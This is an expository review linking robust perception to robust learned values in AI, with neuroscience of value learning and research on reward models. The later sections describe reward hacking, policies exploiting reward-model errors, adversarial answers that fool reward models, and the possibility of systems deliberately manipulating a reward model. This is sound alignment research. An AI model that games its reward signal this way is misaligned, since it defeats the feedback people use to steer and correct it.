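Developers often build a new system on a network that has already learned from a large body of data. This earlier training, called pretraining, can affect which values the new system learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten leading reward models, which are networks trained to predict human approval so that their scores can serve as the reward for another system. The ten were built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers had each reward model score every possible one-word answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, and to many variants of that question. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models more strongly favoured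 words about relationships, such as "love".

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both model families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In their experiments, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more. Models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences.

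This is strong evidence that a system's starting point affects the values it learns from the same feedback. But the language models the reward models were built from already showed the same leanings in the probabilities they assigned to words, before anyone trained them to predict approval. As with the human similarity judgments, the representation the reward models inherited may have influenced their later values because it already reflected values.

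The finding also concerns what a network favours rather than how reliably it recognises things. The Llama and Gemma reward models ranked words about love and success differently even though none of the input was blurred or corrupted.

### Pretrained encoders in agents

Researchers have tested more directly whether pretrained vision helps agents in new conditions. Their experiments mostly measure how often an agent succeeds when its goal is unambiguous.

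Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, modified DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its surroundings and practises in its own predictions. They replaced its encoder with one of two vision networks, DINOv2 or CLIP, which they either froze or kept training. The agents had to pick up objects with a robot arm or drive along a simulated motorway.

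Under mild changes, such as unfamiliar objects in slightly different positions, the pretrained encoders did worse than an encoder trained from scratch, as Schneider and colleagues had found earlier. Under severe changes, they did far better. An agent trained in clear weather with its own encoder lost 87% of its performance in fog and darkness, while one with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 33%. When the robot arm's table had a new texture, the agent with its own encoder did worse than one acting at random. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of DINOv2's layers limited the loss to 28%.

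The better encoders tended to represent familiar and altered scenes in overlapping ways, which is the kind of invariance that robust vision provides. The driving agent was rewarded for covering distance without collisions or unnecessary steering, and Jones and colleagues tested how well it did the same thing when fog made it hard to see. They did not include two possible goals that fit the training equally well but would lead to different behavior in the test. Their results support the claim that robust vision protects an agent's abilities, which everyone in this debate can accept.

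Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Blind Your VLA* that training for robot control can damage a pretrained network's ability to interpret images. They studied OpenVLA, a robot-control model built on a model of images and text. The original model succeeded in 62% of scenes when asked to find a given weather symbol on one of several boards. OpenVLA succeeded in 32% when told to put a carrot on the board with the given symbol. As a remedy, the researchers trained OpenVLA to keep its internal representations similar to those of a separate, unchanging vision network. Average success across five tests with altered textures and images rose from 66% to 72%. Freezing the encoder instead reduced success to 5% or less in every test, whereas the driving agents did well with a frozen encoder.

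The instruction specifies which board to use, so a robot that confuses the symbols for sun and cloud has misunderstood its goal. These failures could look like a change in values because the robot competently puts the carrot somewhere else. Kachaev and colleagues improved the robot's ability to connect an instruction with what it sees. This is a safety benefit for any machine that takes orders, but it doesn't show what the machine would pursue if its training had left the goal unspecified.

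Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, varied how accurately an agent represents a goal it was given. Simulated robots had to reach specified places in a maze, and received their position and other measurements directly, without vision. The researchers described each goal by its exact travel distances from a set of landmarks, then gradually corrupted those distances.

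The corruption barely affected performance. Across sixteen versions in one large maze, average success stayed within 7.6 percentage points of the result with exact distances, even when the description ranked faraway goals in nearly the wrong order. By contrast, a richer encoding of the robot's own position raised success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one learning method. The robots mainly needed help telling their locations apart. Sakib and colleagues gave them the destination as an input, so they never had to learn from rewards which of several goals to adopt.

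## Whether the brain learns values the way it learns to see

Sakib and colleagues told their robots where to go, but an animal has to learn for itself what is worth pursuing, using the same brain it sees with. The third premise of the argument from robust vision is that learning values and learning to see use the same mechanisms. If that is false of the brain, a model's similarity to the brain is no reason to expect it to be true of the model.

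### The case for shared machinery

The forum argument relied on the claim that the human cortex has much the same structure everywhere. Cell atlases of the mouse brain, reviewed in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), support a version of that claim. The atlases, which sort neurons by the genes they use, found thousands of types across the whole brain, with the greatest variety in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Areas of cortex mostly reuse the same types in slightly different proportions. Neuroscientists had once expected great variety in the cortex, and Richard Masland, who had classified the cells of the retina, guessed that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. The review concludes that what an area of cortex does depends mainly on its inputs and on what it has learned from them.

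One such area is the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and contains many neurons that respond to value. Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from it while monkeys chose between juices. The monkey's choices determine the value assigned to each offer. If it takes one drop of grape juice as readily as three drops of apple, the two offers have the same value. Some neurons fire according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it is, much as some neurons in the IT cortex respond to a dog from many angles.

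Position also has little effect on most of these neurons. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) showed monkeys two pie charts representing amounts of water. While the monkeys looked at the charts, 28 of 101 neurons responded to the relative value of the options, and only 7 responded solely to the side the monkey chose.

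Value neurons therefore have a kind of invariance, since their response can stay the same when an option's appearance or location changes. But this describes what the neurons represent after learning, and doesn't show that the monkey learned the value of juice the way it learned what juice looks like.

### Two kinds of error

A brain can learn to see partly by predicting its next sensory input and changing its connections when the prediction is wrong. Input arrives all day, whatever the animal does, and it corrects many predictions at once. An artificial network that predicts the next video frame at a common image size gets 150,528 error signals per frame, one for each pixel value.

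Learning about value depends on a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward that an animal expected and what it got. In reinforcement learning, the usual form is

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\delta.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ the value of the old situation, $V(s')$ the value of the new one, $\gamma$ the discount for delay, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. In the corridor with a coin on square 5, each step of delay multiplies reward by 0.9. Once the agent has learned that square 4 is worth 1, its first step from square 3 to square 4 produces an error of $0+0.9\times1-0=0.9$, and the value of square 3 starts to rise towards 0.9. The error is the same whether the agent attaches these values to the coin or to the square.

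*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) describes an experiment that separates reward from surprise. Six rats looked for sugar in a maze with three arms, which had sugar on 75%, 50% and 25% of valid visits. If a reward counts as 1, a rat that knows these odds has a prediction error of 0.25 when it finds sugar in the best arm and 0.75 when it finds it in the worst. Later, the experimenters changed the odds in the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, and then swapped them. A rat that still expected the odds from before the swap would have an error of −0.875 when the formerly good arm was empty, and would gradually lower its estimate.

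Many dopamine neurons appear to broadcast this error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) linked the theory to recordings in which these neurons fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one did not arrive.

Most obviously, reward prediction errors provide less information than sensory ones, since a reward is one number and often comes rarely. More importantly, a sensory prediction error is the difference between a prediction and input from outside the brain, while a reward prediction error is the difference between a prediction and a reward signal that the brain produces itself. A person who misjudges the position of a door soon finds out, but if the reward signal favours the wrong thing, accurate learning produces the wrong value.

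Learning from sensory surprise changes connections in the brain, whereas wanting less surprise affects decisions. Learning to see and learning values could still coincide if animals were motivated only to avoid sensory surprise, but people seek out novelty and don't spend their days in dark rooms, where there would be little to predict.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has developed an account of the brain that centers on where reward comes from. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents his account as a synthesis of the neuroscience literature.

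The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless early in life and become useful with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies most of it. It runs reflexes and sends reward signals to the rest of the brain. In Byrnes's simplified example, people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but a person's brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

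On this account, the brain needs two visual systems. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. To make this reaction innate, the genome has to connect a detector for such shapes to the circuit for running away. The detector cannot be in the visual cortex, which learns from scratch, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will represent dark shapes. The mouse therefore has a separate detector in its brainstem. Human newborns also seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces.

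If Byrnes is right, the argument from robust vision to robust values is weaker. VOneNet and the networks trained on IT recordings copy the visual cortex, but on his account the innate part of the brain's reward system relies on different visual circuits, which these models leave out. A network could therefore match the IT cortex perfectly and contain nothing that makes food or another person's smile rewarding.

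Byrnes argues that the same could happen with social instincts, such as sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. He has known sociopaths who could say what is honourable or just but had no wish to act on it. They were clearly intelligent, so he infers that an AI could match human intelligence yet lack human social instincts, unless developers worked out how those instincts operate and built them in. A few acquaintances are thin evidence, but they illustrate how someone can know what people value without being motivated by it.

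The cell atlases fit this division well. Areas of cortex share their cell types, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* proposes that the learning regions expand by copying a few modules and the steering regions by adding new cell types for particular jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires precise control of dozens of muscles and information about breathing. The review also cites experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in the steering regions made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain has made some patients feel despair or shame.

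However, this support is not fully independent, because the review thanks Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The variety of cells also doesn't show which ones produce reward, since many have other functions.

The review gives an example of an innate drive that fails when circumstances change. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up earlier and the caribou arrive too late. The caribou still judge the length of the day correctly, but it has become a worse guide to when food is available, so better eyesight would not help.

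### Objections to the division

The steering subsystem is less fixed than "hardwired" suggests. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* notes that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the strength of innate drives. Byrnes accepts such cases but regards them as the result of built-in rules for adjusting a setting, such as one that increases salt intake after repeated shortages. He thinks this differs in kind from the open-ended learning of the cortex.

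The boundary between the two subsystems is also blurred. Signals from the cortex contribute to the calculation of reward, and Byrnes concedes that it is somewhat arbitrary which subsystem a connection between them belongs to. Curiosity is hard to place because, if it rewards an animal for finding things that its cortex predicts badly, the reward depends on what the cortex has learned.

A third objection is that the theory resembles the discredited "triune brain" model, in which evolution added a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that history and argues that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems.

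The account as a whole still needs testing. Byrnes says that nobody has yet carefully reviewed his claims about neuroscience, and that he would have to discard much of his work on AI safety if they proved false. He estimates that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and almost none on what determines the reward.

Even if Byrnes is right, the third premise is partly true. The cortex and striatum learn to predict reward, so the learned value function is in the same broad learning subsystem as the visual cortex. But the reward comes largely from outside that subsystem, so a model that copied only the learning subsystem would need another source of reward.

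### A computation that vision and valuation may share

The best candidate for a specific piece of shared machinery is divisive normalization, in which the brain divides each response by a constant plus the sum of a group of responses:

$$R_i=\frac{x_i}{\sigma+\sum_j x_j}.$$

In vision, $x_i$ is how strongly an image drives neuron $i$, the sum covers a surrounding group of neurons, and $\sigma$ is the constant. According to *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* (2025), the idea was first proposed to explain responses in the cat visual cortex that simpler, linear models could not reproduce.

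Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 and an image drives one neuron at 300 and another at 100. Their responses are $300/410=0.73$ and $100/410=0.24$. If the contrast of the image halves, the drives fall to 150 and 50, but the responses are $150/210=0.71$ and $50/210=0.24$. More generally, if contrast multiplies every drive by $k$, the response is

$$\frac{k x_i}{\sigma+k\sum_j x_j},$$

which approaches $x_i/\sum_j x_j$ as $k$ grows. Contrast has then cancelled out, and what remains is the pattern. *Intact perceptual bias in autism contradicts the decreased normalization model* describes this invariance as a consequence of normalization. It is useful because a dog in fog is still a dog.

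Suppose a brain applies the same formula to value, again with a constant of 10. It learns about four options in two fixed pairs and remembers the normalized results.

| True worth of option | Worth of the other option in its pair | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 30 / (10 + 30 + 10) | 0.60 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 / (10 + 10 + 30) | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 / (10 + 5 + 1) | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 / (10 + 1 + 5) | 0.06 |

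Choices within each pair are always correct because both options have the same denominator. But if the option worth 10 later appears beside the one worth 5, the poorer option has the higher stored value (0.31 versus 0.20).

The size of this effect depends on the company that each option kept. Suppose option $a$ is worth more than option $b$, and the brain learned about them beside options worth $A$ and $B$. The brain will choose $b$ if

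$$\frac{a}{\sigma+a+A}<\frac{b}{\sigma+b+B},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad \frac{a}{b}<\frac{\sigma+A}{\sigma+B}.$$

With $a=10$, $b=5$ and $B=1$, the mistake occurs whenever $A$ is greater than 12. An option worth 10 whose original companion was worth only 13 therefore loses to an option worth 5.

The error comes from reusing a normalized value outside the pair in which the brain learned it. If the brain kept the true values and normalized them afresh for the new pair, it would get $10/25=0.40$ and $5/25=0.20$ and choose correctly. Vision normally does normalize afresh, because every glance supplies new input. Normalization also removes different information in the two cases, so the same computation that makes vision robust can make learned values fragile. An image's overall contrast rarely matters for recognising an object, but an option's absolute value matters a great deal when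 it is compared with new options.

There is direct evidence that value neurons normalize. Yamada and colleagues offered two monkeys a choice between a certain amount of water and a 50% chance of a different amount. They then fitted the equation

$$R=R_{\max}\,\frac{\beta+EV_1}{\sigma+EV_1+EV_2}$$

to the neurons that responded to relative value. $EV_1$ and $EV_2$ are the average amounts of water that the options yield, $R_{\max}$ is the neuron's maximum firing rate, and $\beta$ sets its activity when there is nothing on offer. The equation explained 40% of the variation in average responses, more than the three other forms of relative value that they tested. It fitted poorly when only one of the two options could yield a reward, so normalization may depend on having a real choice. Both options were also on the screen while the monkeys decided, which leaves open whether monkeys store normalized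 values for later.

### What people store

Experiments with people test storage more directly. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about symbols in fixed pairs. In one pair, the better symbol had a 75% chance of paying €1 and the worse a 25% chance. Another pair had the same odds but paid only 10 cents. The worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents on average, and the better 10-cent symbol 7.5 cents. People then chose between the symbols in every combination. They chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the trials in which it appeared, and the worse €1 symbol in only 41%. When these two symbols were paired, people preferred the 10-cent one, even though it was worth less.

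The best-fitting model mixed absolute and relative value, and the relative part grew as learning went on. Padoa-Schioppa likewise says that value neurons in monkeys adapt only partially. People may therefore keep some information about true worth even when they choose badly.

A larger experiment from 2021 tested 800 people with prizes of 10 points and 1 point. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed it in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*. In the critical new pairing, people chose between a 25% chance of 10 points and a 75% chance of 1 point. The first is worth more than three times as much on average, but people chose it only 42% of the time. They relied more on relative value when they had seen the outcomes of both options, or had seen the pairs one after another instead of mixed together. Conditions that made it easier to learn which option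 was better in each pair could thus lead to worse choices later.

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, then asked whether people really divide by a sum. Across eight experiments with 500 people, they compared division with range normalization, which places each reward between the lowest and highest in its group:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

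The two rules give different results when a group gains a third option. The divisive rule, if it divides by the sum without adding a constant, gives an option worth 50 a value of $50/64=0.78$ beside one worth 14, but only $50/96=0.52$ beside options worth 14 and 32. Range normalization gives it a value of 1 in both groups. In the main experiments, people chose the best options from groups of three at least as often as those from pairs, contrary to the divisive rule.

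Range normalization also predicted later choices better, although people valued middling options less than it implied. An option worth 50 is halfway between 14 and 86, so range normalization gives it a score of 0.5. Bavard and Palminteri improved the fit by raising scores to a power that averaged about 3, which reduces 0.5 to roughly 0.13. In another experiment, they often made the best option unavailable, so people chose the middle one more often. People then valued the middle option more, at about the level that range normalization without the added power predicts.

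This result conflicts with the monkey recordings, where the divisive formula beat range normalization. The studies differ in species and in what they measured, and the monkeys could see the size of each reward, whereas people had to learn it from experience. The choice of rule matters little for the third premise, because range normalization also leads to the wrong choice in the new pairing. It gives the option worth 10 a score of 0 when learned beside the one worth 30, and the option worth 5 a score of 1 when learned beside the one worth 1, so the option worth 5 is chosen over the option worth 10.

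Range adaptation also occurs in vision. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) notes that researchers first saw it in the retina, where neurons adjust to the surrounding light. *Adaptive coding occurs in object categorization* reports a similar effect when people sort images that blend faces with houses. They judged the same images more accurately when the other images in the series covered a narrower range. Because neurons can fire only so fast, adapting to the current range of inputs helps them distinguish between inputs within it.

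### Rival explanations

People may make these choices without normalizing value at all. Molinaro and Collins propose that reaching a goal is rewarding in itself. In their model, the subjective reward is

$$r_{\text{total}}=\omega\,r_{\text{goal}}+(1-\omega)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the points won, $r_{\text{goal}}$ records whether the person got the best outcome available, and $\omega$ is the weight on success. Someone who repeatedly picks the winner of a poor pair collects many small successes, which make the option seem better than its points justify. Across seven data sets, this model explained choices as well as range adaptation or better. Among the 800 people, it accounted for the choices of about 34%, compared with 19% for range adaptation, and other models accounted for the rest.

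Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a simpler explanation, in which people tend to repeat what they have done before. Their model learns the true value of each option but adds a repetition bias $b$ when choosing. After each choice,

$$b\leftarrow b+\eta(1-b)\ \text{ for the chosen option},\qquad b\leftarrow b-\eta b\ \text{ for the others in the group},$$

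where $\eta$ is the speed at which habits form. In the example with four options, a person would often have chosen the option worth 5 and rarely the one worth 10, so habit could favour the first even if the person knew the true values.

Wagner and colleagues collected data from 351 people and reanalysed data from 350 more. When two options had the same average reward, people tended to prefer the one they had chosen more often during learning, with a correlation of 0.62. The repetition model outperformed the goal model and every form of normalization the researchers tested. People also rated frequently chosen options as more valuable, so repetition may affect their opinions as well as their choices.

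On any of these accounts, people can learn to choose correctly in familiar pairs and then favour the worse option in a new pair. That is a failure of a learned value as this report uses the term, whether the stored number or habit causes it.

Rats make the same mistake as people. In *Reference Point-Dependent Reinforcement Learning in Humans and Rats*, Ferguson, Soukupova and colleagues gave both species closely matched tasks with two fixed pairs of images. Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (2026) reports that both preferred the better image from the less rewarding pair to the worse image from the more rewarding pair, even when the image from the more rewarding pair had been rewarded more often. A model that judges each outcome against the average for its pair fitted both species best, although the species differed in some details. The bias is therefore unlikely to depend on language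 or on how people interpret instructions. A model that learned values as brains do might well have the same bias.

### Evidence from brain damage and drugs

Brain damage that impaired either seeing or valuing but spared the other would show that the two don't use exactly the same tissue. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, compared six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps the area Yamada and colleagues recorded from, with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. All read hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find and kill a whole group. In the 13 most divisive dilemmas about harming someone in person, the six patients approved of the harm more often than either comparison group. They answered like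 the others when a dilemma involved no such harm.

The patients had normal intelligence, so a general failure to understand the dilemmas probably doesn't explain their answers. Nor are the answers clearly wrong, since many philosophers would agree that saving more lives justifies the harm. The result shows that damage to this region can change moral judgement, but not how the patients would act or how they had acquired their values.

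Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal stops pursuing something it no longer wants. Gallagher, McMahan and Schoenbaum (1999), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Representation of Incentive Value in Associative Learning*, taught rats that a light signalled food, then paired the food with an injection that causes nausea. Intact rats then approached the food cup less when the light came on. Rats with orbitofrontal damage had learned about the light normally and had come to dislike the food, but they approached the cup as before. Izquierdo, Suda and Murray (2004), in *Bilateral Orbital Prefrontal Cortex Lesions in Rhesus Monkeys Disrupt Choices Guided by Both Reward Value and Reward Contingency*, found a similar deficit in monkeys. After eating their fill of one food, four monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were less likely than six without such damage to avoid the objects that covered that food.

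These animals recognised the light and had come to dislike the food or want it less, but they did not connect the two. Recognising the light more accurately would not have helped them do so.

A healthy brain can make that connection very fast. *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, by Byrnes, describes an experiment in which rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it before they had tasted any salt in their new state. If the lever had a stored value that only reward prediction errors could change, that value would still have been negative. Byrnes suggests that the learning subsystem predicts the taste of salt and the steering subsystem, which is outside the cortex, evaluates that prediction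 against the body's current needs, allowing the rats' behaviour to adapt.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide evidence about the learning signal itself. Dopamine agonists stimulate dopamine receptors, and some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, surveyed 3,090 patients. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1% had an impulse control disorder (compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating), compared with 6.9% of the others. About 5% of all the patients had a gambling problem. The survey could not prove that the drugs were responsible, because doctors had not assigned them at random.

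One proposed mechanism is that an agonist keeps stimulating receptors when dopamine should dip after a loss, so that the brain learns less from losses than from wins. Suppose a bet costs 1 and returns 1.8 half the time. The gambler gains 0.8 or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average loss of 0.1. If negative errors change the learned value only half as much as positive ones, the value settles where

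$$0.8-V=\tfrac12(1+V),$$

which gives $V=0.2$. The bet now seems worth taking, even if the gambler sees every card and remembers every result correctly. The separation from perception is not perfect, however, because drugs that act on dopamine can also cause visual hallucinations.

### Separate storage and a shared learning rule

The lesion studies suggest that the brain stores or uses values partly in different tissue from that needed to recognise objects, but both tissues could still learn by the same rule. Damage to the visual cortex, for example, can blind people without making them deaf, yet the visual and auditory cortex could learn in the same way. The drug evidence concerns learning more directly, but a single rule would also produce different results if a drug distorted the errors used for learning.

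Some models use one learning rule for both perception and values. A thesis by Li describes networks that learn to seek reward without a separate rule for learning from it. Their connections change only through local prediction and noise. When these networks can choose between tasks, they form preferences that depend on the pattern of noise and on their initial state. Changing the architecture or the learning rate can bias those preferences. Even if the brain has a single rule for seeing and valuing, knowing that rule would not be enough to predict what a system using it would come to favour.

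## What happens when a learned value is optimised

When an agent acts on values it has learned almost correctly, it tests them harder than ordinary photographs test a vision network. An agent that looks for the actions its value function scores highest will tend to find actions whose scores are too high, whereas ordinary photographs aren't chosen because the network is likely to get them wrong.

### How choosing the best option selects for errors

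Suppose every option is truly worth 10, and an agent estimates each one at either 8 or 12 with equal probability. Its estimates are right on average. If it compares two options and takes the one with the higher estimate, that estimate will be 12 three times out of four, for an average of 11. With ten options, the highest estimate will almost always be 12, so the agent will almost always get 2 less than it expects.

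When options differ in true value, a search finds some mixture of better options and bigger errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the mixture. Let $X$ be an option's true value and $Z$ the error in its score. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other, an option with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true value of

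$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error. Searching harder still pays, though less than the agent expects.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous than small errors everywhere. Suppose a value function scores 999 options in 1,000 perfectly, but gives the remaining one a score of 10 when its true value is −10. The true values of the other options are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so very few exceed 4. The table gives the average score and true value of the option the agent picks under this value function and under one that makes small errors everywhere (with both variances equal to 1).

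| Options compared | Small errors: score | Small errors: true value | Rare large errors: score | Rare large errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | −5.1 |

With ten options, the value function with rare errors gives the better result. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one option is disastrous, and the agent will then choose it. Yet a test on 100 random options would miss the flaw about 90% of the time.

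### Reward models as classifiers

Reward models provide the most direct route from robust perception to robust values, because a reward model is a kind of classifier. It learns from pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, where people preferred one answer to the other. Its scores $R$ imply a probability that people will prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}.$$

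Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A second system, the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the policy acts as an adversary, because its training pushes it towards whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call the result reward hacking. A reward model that resisted adversarial inputs would leave the policy fewer errors to exploit, so in this case a classifier's robustness is part of what makes a value robust.

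However, the search is less restricted than an attack on an image. An image attack has a budget that keeps the altered picture close to the original. Developers of language models usually limit how far the policy as a whole moves from the model it started as, $\pi_0$. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

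which is zero if the policy $\pi$ has not changed and grows as it favours answers that the original model would rarely have given. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. Such a limit does not keep any particular answer close to one that people have judged. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small budget.

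### How far a reward model can be trusted

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy optimises harder. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. Scores from the large model, which represented the true reward, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-$n$ selection, the curve was

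$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ how fast it erodes. The reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers had proposed this formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

Small, normally distributed errors could not have made the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Length and quality would then occur together in training, as the coin and the wall do in CoinRun, and making the reward model robust to typing errors would not help it tell length from quality.

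Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably more, although they compared only two policy sizes. They thought their formulas might fail for systems that could deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the GPT-3 models of the time could not do.

Collecting more human judgements also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. They proved that the average gain $\Delta$ over the original policy satisfies

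$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. While $K$ is the smaller term, a bigger budget can help. Beyond that point the data set the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit by only about 38%.

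Aouad and colleagues then repeated Gao's kind of experiment, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth with the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. The diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula.

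The proof assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest. But real reward models generalise to new answers through their representations, so better representations could in principle let them learn more from the same data. Growth was just as slow for all three sizes of reward model in the experiment, but the experiment did not vary how human-like the representations were.

### Attacking and repairing reward models

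*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) called adversarial vulnerability a serious problem for existing alignment proposals and warned that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable. Leading reward models have since proved easy to fool. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. The disagreement suggested that the first model was overrating an unusual and poor answer. The attacks succeeded over 80% of the time against three top reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the highly rated answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

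In a separate test that used a large reward model to measure quality, this attack worked on all the test prompts. An older method that swaps words for synonyms worked on 18.8% of them, and on none under a stricter standard that required the answer to be very bad. Passing a test of small edits therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a freer search. The synonym attack may also have been too weak to reveal much, since Tamber and colleagues found that models can look more robust than they are when an attacker gets few attempts.

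Adversarial training helped. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. But the attack relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it would tend to miss errors that both models share.

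Defences against one kind of attack often fail against another, as they do in vision. Tamber and colleagues trained models to resist misspellings, strategic word swaps, irrelevant inserted sentences, and small changes to the numbers that represent each word. Each defence alone had gaps. Training on word swaps, for example, did not protect well against inserted sentences. Combining the methods gave broader protection, and policies trained with the resulting reward models were better aligned and hacked those reward models less.

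The changes to the numbers behind each word came from projected gradient descent, a method researchers had earlier used to make image classifiers robust. This kind of track record would support an analogy between vision and values, since a technique from one field has helped in the other with little modification. It supports Fort's hope of reusing ideas from computer vision, but not copying the brain, because the technique is a form of adversarial training and works on networks that don't particularly resemble a brain.

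A reward model can even become more robust without any change to how it represents its input. *HARVE* (2026) introduced a test with 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacking answers, on which eight reward models failed badly in particular categories. The proposed repair leaves the body of the network alone and edits only the last step, which turns the network's internal activity $h$ into a score $w^{\top}h$. If $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the activity associated with hacking, removing them from the weights gives

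$$w'=w-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w^{\top}u_i)\,u_i.$$

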